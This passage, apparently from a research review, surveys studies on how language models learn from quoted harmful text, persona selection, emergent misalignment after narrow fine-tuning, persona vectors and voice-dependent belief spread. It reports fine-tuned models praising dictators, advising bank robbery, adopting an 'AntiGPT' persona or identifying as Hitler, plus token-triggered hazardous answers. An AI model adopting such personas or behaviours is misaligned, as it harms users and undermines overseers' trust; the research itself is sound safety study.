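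In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the model still learned from the text they left unmasked. They fine-tuned it on facts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names. Names appeared in 34.3% of its answers after ordinary fine-tuning and in 4.1% after masking. The masked model still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% before any fine-tuning. Asked what one author was known for, it replied, "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit."

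This is a success for copyrighted names but a warning for Hale's accusation, because the model learned the information from the unmasked words. If a developer masks "Norlanders are thieves" but leaves the reporter's line about shopkeepers who now fear Norlander customers, the model can still learn from that line to associate Norlanders with theft. Masking applies to particular strings of tokens, and a harmful claim can be worded in many ways.

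Words masked from the loss also continue to influence later predictions as context. Yuan and colleagues replaced about a tenth of the tokens in ordinary training text with plausible wrong ones, which made the model worse at predicting clean text. Masking the loss on exactly those tokens undid none of the damage. When they instead kept the loss and attached a learned mark to each wrong token, so that the model could adjust later predictions for its unreliability, they undid about 40% of the damage.

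Their wrong tokens were errors that the following text did not fit, whereas a real quotation usually fits what follows it. The effect of masking a quotation therefore depends on the text that comes next. If a developer leaves the slur in a hostile post out of the loss but keeps the bigot's next sentence in, the model learns to continue from a slur in the bigot's manner. If the next sentence is a rebuttal, the model learns to object. One recipe in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. The model first trains in the ordinary way on a mixture of harmful and harmless documents. It trains on them again at the end of pretraining, when the loss covers only the moral reflections inserted into them.

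A developer can hide harmful words completely by replacing them with a blank token. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared this with masking in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring a model's medical ability by fine-tuning took about four times as much text after replacement as after masking, so the masked models had evidently learned something from reading the medical words. That is a drawback if the model is meant to be ignorant of the material, but a model that has to recognise and answer propaganda needs to have read some.

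Other methods penalize harmful tokens instead of ignoring them. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each training token contributes to a model's toxic output, selects at most 2% of all tokens, and reverses the sign of their loss, so that training makes them less likely. This cut toxicity to as little as a tenth of its level in untreated models. Because the estimate depends on a token's effect on the model's output, the method should in principle select harmful language in a quotation only if the model learns to use that language outside quotations.

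A penalty has drawbacks that a mask does not. Penalizing Hale's speech would teach the model that she probably didn't say those words. Wang and colleagues also tried a penalty, and it made their model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, while masking did not.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) let a model learn to write harmful sentences, but only after a special token. They put the token directly before each hazardous sentence in a collection of biology papers and masked only the token. Because the token comes first, it conditions every word of the sentence, which a warning at the end cannot do. They then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse when it was absent.

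Without the token, a 14-billion-parameter model got 17.9% of hazardous multiple-choice questions right, down from 79.2%. Its score on ordinary biology and general knowledge fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. The fine-tuning taught refusal directly, so the result does not show how much the marked pretraining achieved by itself.

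## How a model infers who is speaking and learns to speak as them

Most harmful sentences have no marker in front of them, so a model has to estimate from the text who is writing and what that person is likely to write next. Next-word prediction rewards a good estimate. Andreas imagines a passage that starts to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so a model that relies only on the usual facts about root vegetables will predict the rest badly. It does better by inferring what else a person with this belief would believe. Similarly, if a model infers that a resentful neighbour wrote the hostile post about Norlanders, it can predict the accusation that follows "I'm done being polite", and probably the next complaint too.

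### Recovering the author from the text

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, A, others believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists ten statements which that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, left out any information about who wrote them, and trained a small network to predict each next item.

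Of the articles the network wrote, 31% were consistent with a believer in A, 33% with a believer in B, and 36% only with someone who believes everything. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the network had learned to keep each article consistent with one type of author. A simple classifier, given the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article, identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to its average value for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time, so its estimate of the author also affected what it wrote.

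Andreas describes an older experiment by Radford and colleagues on a more realistic case, product reviews. They trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the neuron at one extreme or the other, the network wrote praise or complaints. A reviewer's opinion of a product is a stance, so predicting words can teach a network to represent stance without labels. Reviews make this easy, though, because nearly every reviewer speaks in their own voice.

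Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, extended the idea from single authors to groups. They hypothesized that authors who tend to be truthful, such as the BBC and *The New York Times*, share habits of style and belief, and that a model represents the whole group as one persona. They fine-tuned the Alpaca model on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested it on 164 questions about unrelated topics. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, even though learning that blood type has no effect on personality, for example, doesn't help a model answer questions about climate. Training on false answers lowered the share to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it.

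Many of those questions rest on a false assumption, so the model could have improved partly by learning to say no. On a second set of misconceptions, the figure rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, although training on false answers still cut it to 31%. Joshi and colleagues therefore built a cleaner test with arithmetic. They invented operators, each with a true and a false meaning, and trained a small network from scratch on equations by invented authors who used one meaning or the other. In one version, two of the four authors were nearly always right and two nearly always wrong. In the other, each author was right about different operators. A classifier could predict from the network's internal state whether its next answer would be true, but this was harder when no group of authors was consistently truthful.

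People who write that Norlanders are thieves probably share other opinions and a writing style. A model that learns the sentence as an author's own view may therefore also pick up some of those opinions and that style.

### What sort of character would say this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this reasoning to chatbots. Pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, as a novelist does. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The persona selection model predicts that training on a prompt x and reply y will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

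In its strictest form, this treats each training example as evidence about the character, in the sense of Bayes' rule. Suppose that before fine-tuning there is a 0.01 chance that the Assistant is malicious and a 0.99 chance that it is helpful. Asked for ordinary code, a malicious character writes insecure code with probability 0.5, while a helpful one does so by accident with probability 0.01. After one insecure example:

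P(malicious) = (0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.005 ÷ 0.0149 ≈ 0.34

A second independent example raises the probability to 0.96. The change is this large because the malicious character is fifty times as likely to write such code. If the user had asked for insecure code, a helpful character would be just as likely to write it, and the probability would stay at 0.01. This is why stating the intent can change what a model learns from the same code.

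Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, and the best-known experiment on the subject bears them out.

### Narrow training, broad change

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw. None of the examples dealt with ethics or politics, yet the fine-tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

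*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the rate is about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and alignment fell in all four.

These rates are in the direction the character account predicts, but they are lower than it predicts. Taken literally, the calculation above would make a malicious Assistant certain after 6,000 examples, yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time. Some of those answers may have come from a malicious character responding to questions that gave it no occasion to show malice, but a mixture of characters, or a change that only partly affects the Assistant, seems at least as likely.

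Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that emergent misalignment can come from training data other than code. They had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to thousands of questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Models fine-tuned on the wrong answers became broadly misaligned, but those fine-tuned on the correct ones did not. One model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

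Training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than training on absurd advice. The persona selection model offers an explanation. Absurd advice could also come from someone joking, whereas a plausible and dangerous error suggests someone who means harm or does not care. Models trained on the absurd advice did produce more satirical replies, but the judge counted those as incoherent, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

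Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, which gives the model a numerical reward for its own answers and no examples to copy. Rewarding wrong answers still caused broad misalignment. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes named the character it was adopting, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". The reward does not describe a character, so the model must have learned these characters in earlier training.

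The effect was weaker on natural text. Fine-tuning on human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Most of the strong results come from thousands of synthetic examples that all suggest the same kind of speaker, which web text rarely does.

A model can also adopt a harmful outlook from text that contains nothing harmful. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* reported this for biographical facts about Hitler, and Berczi, Kim and colleagues reran the experiment in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about individually harmless facts, such as his birthplace, daily habits and taste in music. The model gave Hitler's details as its own in 71% of answers to questions about its name and family after two passes through the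 data, and in 99% after five.

Berczi and colleagues produced the same shift in identity and values in Llama 3.3 70B without fine-tuning, by putting the facts in the prompt. After about ten facts, the model identified as Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions dropped from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score dropped less, from about 91 to 74. None of these facts contains anything for a toxicity filter to remove, because the harm is in the character they describe together.

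Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and old bird names caused essentially no such shift when placed in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a coherent character to shift to, one widely described in its pretraining data. Councillor Hale is too obscure to be that character, but the angry nativist politician is a familiar type, and a few of Hale's habits might be enough to suggest it.

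### Characters inside the network

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model already knows, the model should contain some trace of that character beforehand. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They trained it on GPT-4o's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features. Then they compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested the thousand that had risen most by adding each one to the original model's activations.

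Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. Wang and colleagues call the strongest one the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues report that this feature responds to "quotes from morally questionable characters" in pretraining documents.

Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues in which adding a vector produced its trait, and in which prompts and training data both moved a model along the same direction. Developers can use these vectors to screen training data for examples that would push a model towards a trait. They can also add a vector during training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* explains that this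 removes the pressure on the model to move in that direction by itself.

Nadaf came closer than these studies to holding the words fixed while changing the speaker. Nadaf ran an ordinary assistant model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, over identical responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response tokens were the same, any difference in the activations had to come from who the model had been told was speaking. Nadaf did this in four fields, including code and medicine, and reduced each set of differences to a few main directions, called a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

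Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The model therefore already had something that could carry a reckless persona before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. This could have come from pretraining or post-training, since the model had been through both. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to portray a reckless adviser at all. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, about a third of the misalignment disappeared. The fine-tuned model may also express the trait in other ways, or removal may work less well at that stage.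 The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### The reporter and the bigot

Almost all of this evidence concerns a single speaker, usually the Assistant. The report on Hale's speech has a reporter and a quoted bigot, and a model that predicts the report well has to represent both, because the best prediction depends on Hale inside the quotation marks and on the reporter after they close. Andreas argues that models infer the beliefs of people mentioned in a text as well as those of its author. In one example, GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who has never seen objects fall in a vacuum. The model had Pat predict that a bowling ball would land before a leaf, and then wrote in the narrator's voice that this was wrong.

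That is one selected example from a 2022 model, but it shows the two estimates that a careful reader would keep separate. The calculation used for the insecure code can also estimate whether the writer of a text about Norlanders is hostile. The probabilities below are invented, and the prior probability of hostility is again 0.01.

| Text | Probability that a hostile writer produces it | Probability that an ordinary writer produces it | Chance that the writer is hostile |
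|---|---|---|---|
| "Norlanders are thieves" as the writer's own claim | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| A straight report of Hale's line from the rally | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.015 |
| The accusation followed by a rebuttal | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

Any reporter at the rally might print Hale's line, so printing it is strong evidence about Hale but weak evidence about the reporter. A rebuttal that quotes the line makes it less likely that the writer is hostile. The same three words can therefore raise, barely change or lower the estimated probability of a hostile writer, depending on the text around them, and this is the clearest reason to expect stance to matter.

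What the Assistant learns from the report depends on which of the two voices it resembles. Marks and colleagues describe research by Lu and colleagues that places the Assistant near helpful, professional human characters in a model's activations. A reporter resembles those characters much more than Hale does, so the persona selection model predicts that an Assistant trained on news coverage of the rally will report slurs when someone asks about them and otherwise not use them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tests this more directly by placing the same sentences in different voices.

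The toxic persona feature complicates this. It activates on quotations from villains and also drives misconduct in the Assistant, so the model uses some of the same representations for quoted speech and its own. A corpus full of Hale's speeches could leave the default Assistant polite while teaching the model a more detailed bigoted persona that later fine-tuning could select. The evidence does not show that quotations created the feature. Hostile first-person posts may have formed it, and it may activate on quotations because they sound like those posts.

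### How far the account goes

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona selection model is. At one extreme, the language model has no goals of its own, and any goals belong to the character it simulates. At the other, the model has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. The researchers found evidence against the simplest version of the first view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in the user's turn, in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model predicted the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model predicted each result about 50% of the time.

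The Assistant was not speaking in that message, but its preferences seem to have shaped the prediction. One explanation Marks and colleagues offer is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits spread to other voices. If so, traits from other voices can presumably spread to the Assistant too.

Speaking as someone is also different from adopting their beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures and compared these versions with one they made emergently misaligned. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true from false statements using a model's activations, and challenged each model on the false claims it had made.

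| | Fine-tuned to play a historical figure | Emergently misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of false claims towards "true" on the probe (0 = false, 1 = true) | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Defended the false claim when challenged | 14.2% | 56% |
| Reasoned consistently from the claim | 34.5% | 82% |

The model playing Darwin would assert that light travels through an invisible ether and then withdraw the claim under mild pressure, often while staying in character. The emergently misaligned model moved much further on all three measures, although only 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. A model given more intensive character training fell between the two on the probe but defended its claims as often as the emergently misaligned model. The challenges matter because the probe may track how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. A model can therefore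 learn from harmful text to play a convincing bigot on request while its own view of Norlanders hardly changes.

The amount a trained behaviour spreads from one field to another is fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one field and measured the same behaviour in others. They converted each rate to a probit, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve that corresponds to that rate. Plotted this way, the rates in the training field and in another field fell close to one straight line for all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned.

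The researchers then predicted each model's spread from a line fitted to the other four. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a much flatter line than the rest when trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested on medicine. Updating only the last three layers of a model also flattened the line for unsafe advice, though not for flattery. Someone who has the line can therefore estimate how far a trait will spread, but cannot use it to predict which character a new document will suggest to the model.

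In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask why a behaviour sometimes stays in the context where a model learned it, which is the part of the problem closest to quotation. They propose that a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when nobody gives other instructions, influences every other persona the model adopts. A behaviour learned in a context that evokes the default should then spread widely, while one learned in a context that evokes a distant character should stay local. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 instructions. The further an instruction's persona was from the default before training, the more the behaviour stayed in its training context, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

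Zhao and colleagues measured distances between instructions given to a chatbot, and their results may not hold for a voice inside a newspaper story. If they do, Hale at the rally is far from the default persona, and much of what a model learns from her speech should apply only to speakers like her. A courteous, well-organised article that insinuates the same thing about Norlanders reads far more like an assistant's own prose. A vocabulary-based filter is most likely to leave that kind of text in the corpus, and its effects may spread furthest.

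## The same sentences as own reply, reported thought and commentary

Zhao and colleagues changed the instructions under which a model learned a behaviour. A stricter test of voice keeps the training sentences identical and changes only who is presented as saying them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using sentences about personal failings and strengths instead of hate speech.

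### Six beliefs about the self

They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a person's reactions come from a few core beliefs about the self, such as "I am incapable". The same belief affects what someone thinks when the bus is late, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. If a language model can acquire such a belief from text, training it on one kind of reaction should change the other kinds too.

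Wu and colleagues chose three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. They combined 173 everyday situations, adapted from clinical cases, with questions such as "What went through your mind?" to make 343 prompts. GPT-4o answered each prompt seven times in the first person, once from each belief and once neutrally. An invented example of a reply from the incapable speaker is "Typical, I can't even catch a bus." Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

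The researchers then fine-tuned ten open-weight models on one belief at a time, which gave six versions of each model. They tested the versions on an inventory of 96 situations written by clinicians, each with a question and six possible replies, one per belief. Nine other clinicians, who did not know the key, matched replies to the intended belief 79.5% of the time, where guessing would give 16.7%. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply, averaged over its tokens, and counted the most probable reply as the model's choice, so the models wrote nothing during this test.

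The main analysis used only the 60 situations that called for something the training prompts had not, such as a rule for living, a way of coping or an explanation of an event. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points depending on the model. Wu and colleagues call this rise the spread of the belief. Training on the neutral replies did not produce it.

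Training generally moved the models towards the specific belief, not just towards a positive or negative outlook. When they chose a reply with the same outlook as the trained belief, they picked that exact belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if only their outlook had changed. The exception was "unlovable", which moved the models more towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable" itself. The clinicians also confused those two more than any other pair of negative beliefs.

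The belief also appeared when the model spoke as an assistant. During training, the system prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers replaced this prompt with the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, or removed it, the spread was still 44% to 88% as large. The versions did not become misaligned in general. At most one of 800 answers to the standard questions about emergent misalignment was misaligned, compared with 71 to 139 of 800 for models fine-tuned on bad advice.

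### Four presentations of one set of sentences

For three of the ten models, Wu and colleagues repeated the training with the same sentences in four presentations:

- The model gives the sentence as its own reply in a conversation.
- The sentence is the thought of another person, after an account of what happened to him and the words "Sam thought:".
- The sentence is an entry in the model's own thought record, a log of thoughts that therapists ask patients to keep.
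- The sentence is an example on a therapy worksheet.

The table gives the spread to the untrained kinds of response, in percentage points.

| Model | Own reply | Sam's thought | Own thought record | Worksheet example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The order is the same in all three models. Differences in how hard the presentations are to learn don't explain it, since the loss on held-out situations fell by similar amounts in all four, and Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet best but spread the belief least from it. A model can therefore learn to predict a sentence equally well in two settings but be influenced by it to different degrees, which counts against the hypothesis that only the words matter.

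However, the frames did not make the sentences harmless. Attributing the thoughts to Sam removed only a fifth to a quarter of the spread, and even the worksheet left 51% to 61% of it. A developer who rewrote confessions of worthlessness as reports about somebody else would still be training the model towards worthlessness.

Grammatical person does not explain the differences. The thought record uses "I" and belongs to the model, yet it spread the belief less than a third-person report about Sam did. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extra effect comes from the model producing the reactions as its own replies. But their four presentations also differ in format. The inventory is a conversation and scores the candidate answers as the model's replies, so training on the model's own replies resembles the test more closely than training on worksheets does. Some of the advantage may therefore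 come from practice with the test's format.

To check whether the models had learned the belief as Sam's or as their own, the researchers rewrote the inventory to ask about Sam instead of the model. After training on Sam's thoughts, a model's answers about Sam shifted more than its answers about itself. After training on its own replies, the reverse was true. The gap between the two shifts differed between the two groups of models by 3.8 points in Llama, 2.3 in Qwen and 3.4 in Gemma, which is small next to the total spread. The researchers also asked about Jordan, a person who never appeared in training, and got results similar to those for Sam. Most of what the models learned was evidently a general tendency that they applied to themselves, Sam and Jordan, rather than a fact about Sam.

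It is less clear whether that tendency counts as a belief. Wu and colleagues measured the probability Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each reply after the bare prompt "Say something." and subtracted this from the reply's score in the inventory. The spread fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same outlook. Training had therefore mostly made the model more likely to produce such sentences in any context. A pervasive low opinion of oneself would have this effect, but so would a rise in the probability of certain phrasings, like the leak between contexts in the Norlander calculation. The models trained to sound incapable also said "I don't know" more often to questions they could answer, which is easier to explain by an outlook than by phrasing.

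In another experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced part of the training replies for a negative belief, either with neutral replies or with replies from the other two negative beliefs. Replies from the other beliefs weakened the model's preference for the target belief by 6.2 points more than neutral replies did. A newspaper archive in which Councillor Hale, her allies and her opponents all speak might therefore teach a less definite attitude than a forum where everyone agrees, although the experiment included no opponents.

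The researchers varied voice but barely varied stance, since no presentation was designed to reject the thoughts. The therapy worksheet came closest, because therapists generally use worksheets to help patients examine their thoughts. It also produced the least spread, but as it was the only such format, the effect of its purpose can't be separated from that of its layout.

Extending the result from self-doubt to prejudice is also a big step. The training replies almost never stated the belief, whereas "Norlanders are thieves" states it outright. Assistants also get a lot of training against insulting groups of people, and presumably much less against having a low opinion of themselves, so a model may be less likely to pick up prejudice from a report of Hale's speech than self-doubt from Sam's thoughts. But the experiment does show that attributing a sentence to someone else gives little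 protection by itself.

The effect of a prompt depends on voice in a similar way, without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) builds on the finding that a model can become broadly misaligned for the length of a conversation if its prompt contains enough examples of harmful answers. These examples are normally written as a series of questions and answers with the last answer left blank, which prompts the model to continue the pattern. The same text can also appear as a retrieved document, a software tool's output or a record of the model's own earlier replies. In experiments that held the harmful text fixed, the text was necessary for broad misalignment but not sufficient. The effect depended heavily on whether the prompt set the text up as behaviour to continue, and the role attached to the message could change the effect further.

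### An approving or disapproving voice during pretraining

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on a few hundred sentences. Minder and colleagues instead tried to add a voice during pretraining. They wrote a constitution of 35 principles on matters such as honesty, autonomy and harm. A language model then read the beginning of a web document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, as an assistant who holds those principles. In the middle of the hostile post about Norlanders, an invented reflection might read, "I won't judge a whole people by one neighbour's grievance."

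Minder and colleagues inserted reflections into every pretraining document that a safety classifier had scored as harmful and into an equally large random sample of harmless ones, about 10% of the documents in total. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. A special marker came before each reflection, and the same marker opened the assistant's replies in post-training.

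The main version of the method trained the model on both the reflections and the documents around them, including hostile ones. It also blocked the rest of each document from using the reflection as context, so the model learned to continue the bigot's post as if the reflection weren't there. The reflections added a separate voice that the model could learn, without softening the bigot's voice in the data.

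The larger experiment trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then gave them all the same post-training. One test had 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which complied with the constitution. The model with reflections throughout pretraining chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the untreated model. On moral dilemmas from an outside benchmark, it chose the risky option, such as deceiving someone, 18.2 points less often. It also resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, better than the untreated model.

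Another model received the harmful documents as input but was not trained to predict them, and it showed no comparable gain on the dilemmas. A model that received the reflections only at the end of pretraining did not improve on the dilemmas either, though it resisted jailbreaks well. So on these dilemmas, including a well-behaved voice from the start helped, but masking the harmful text did not.

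The added voice had little effect until post-training made it the assistant's own. At the end of pretraining, the model with reflections scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the untreated model 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared during post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered and reflected in that first-person voice. When Minder and colleagues replaced these answers with ordinary ones to the same questions, the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared.

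They also removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with reflections still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never cited it. The assistant had therefore learned something from the voice in the pretraining reflections.

The closest test of voice changed the reflections one feature at a time, in smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens. Three of these changes cost nearly all the gain on the constitution test and left the model close to the untreated one:

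- Writing the reflections in the third person.
- Replacing them with short summaries of the document.
- Keeping the reflections but no longer training the model to predict the harmful documents around them.

All three still improved resistance to jailbreaks slightly. The results with summaries suggest that extra neutral text about a document does little to teach values, so the judgement in the reflections probably matters. The results with the third-person version suggest that this judgement needs to be in the first person. It is harder to explain why masking the documents removed the gain, because the model still read them and trained on the reflections. Perhaps a model that never learns to predict a hostile post also understands it less well, and so learns less from the objection to it.

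Each of these comparisons is weak evidence on its own. At this scale, the model with reflections scored 37%, the untreated model scored 26%, and guessing gives 25%, so all the variants fall within a narrow range. The published confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs. The third-person version was also at a disadvantage unrelated to how pretraining works, because its post-training conversations were in the first person and so matched the original reflections better than the third-person ones.

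When a stronger model rechecked 975 documents that the classifier had put in its most severe category of harm, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Many of the reflections meant for harmful text must have been about ordinary pages, such as safety data sheets and source code. The gains therefore show the benefit of giving the model a voice with definite values more than the benefit of rebutting propaganda.

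The two studies' results on grammatical person seem to conflict. Using "I" was not enough in the thought record, but the reflections lost most of their benefit without it. The thought record used "I" in a document instead of in the model's own reply, while the third-person reflections appeared where the assistant speaks but did not use "I". Text may shape the assistant most when it uses "I" and appears where the assistant speaks, though neither experiment tested the combinations side by side.

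### First and third person inside the network

If voice affects what a model learns, the model has to represent the difference between speaking for oneself and describing someone else. The clearest measurements of this come from research on pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction in the activations of 25 open-weight models that separates painful situations from frightening, unpleasant or neutral ones. They subtracted the average activations for the control sentences from the average for sentences about pain, then scored new text by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. Sentences about a third person's pain scored lower than sentences about the speaker's own.

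*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) compared first-person and third-person versions of the same sentences in three models. Relative to control sentences in the same grammatical person, first-person pain moved the activations 2.1 times as far along the direction as third-person pain in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.0 times as far in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9 times as far in Qwen2.5-32B.

The pronoun alone accounts for little of this. Given one first-person and one third-person sentence about pain, the direction distinguished them correctly 80% to 86% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% for control sentences and 50% for guessing. Ferrara also built a direction from the third-person sentences alone. Its cosine similarity to the first-person direction was between 0.63 and 0.73, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The models therefore mostly represented the pain itself and, to a smaller extent,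 whose pain it was.

Vocabulary alone can produce results of this kind. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the pain analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging these lists over a sentence was enough to rank pain sentences above controls 85% to 88% of the time. A direction that separates two sets of sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model represents anything beyond the words.

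The effect of voice is better supported than the direction as a whole. Tagliabue and colleagues compared conversations in which a user mistreats the model with conversations in which the user is suffering. The gap in scores between the two was large in language models, but much smaller or reversed in static embeddings. They also rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". This removed about half of the score's rise above neutral conversations, although nearly all the words stayed the same. Users who insult themselves may also seem distressed, which lowers the score on its own, so the drop may not be due entirely to the change of target.

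It is doubtful that the direction marks harm to the model in particular. Tagliabue and colleagues measured it just before the model replies, and note that it could follow whoever is speaking. Ferrara aimed the same 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker and the user. Harm to the assistant scored highest in 15 of 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B, mostly early ones, and in 3 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. In the later layers of all three models, harm to other people usually scored higher.

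For the news report about Hale, the relevant distinction is between a speaker's own state and a reported one. The matched sentences are better evidence for that distinction than for a sense of self. But they test what happens when a model reads, and learning could follow a different pattern. Llama-3.1-8B appears in both lines of work. It moved about twice as far along the pain direction for first-person pain as for third-person pain, but its own replies spread a belief only 1.3 times as far as Sam's thoughts did. Pain and self-doubt are different subjects, and one model cannot establish a relationship, but the comparison suggests that a model can distinguish two voices quite sharply when reading and still learn much the same thing from both.

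## How descriptions in the third person turn into behaviour

Wu and colleagues' models learned something from Sam's thoughts, but they had practised writing those thoughts. Much of what people write about a speaker doesn't quote the speaker at all. For example, a profile of Councillor Hale might report, without quoting her, that she turns away Norlander tenants. A model trained on that profile sees a description of her behaviour but has none of her speech to copy.

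Models can sometimes act on information that appeared in their training data but is absent from the current prompt. This is called out-of-context learning, and the clearest experiments on it use invented chatbots.

### From a stored fact to an action

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, made up seven chatbots and described what each one does. The Pangolin chatbot answers in German, for example, and the Aardvark chatbot replies to a country's name with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on these descriptions, with no sample replies from any of the chatbots, and then gave the models a question and a chatbot's name. If a model prompted as Pangolin is asked about the weather in English and answers in German, it must have drawn on the descriptions, because the prompt never mentions German.

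To turn a third-person description into behaviour, a model has to store the description in a usable form, recognise that it is about whoever the model is now speaking as, and carry out the behaviour. It can fail at any of these steps.

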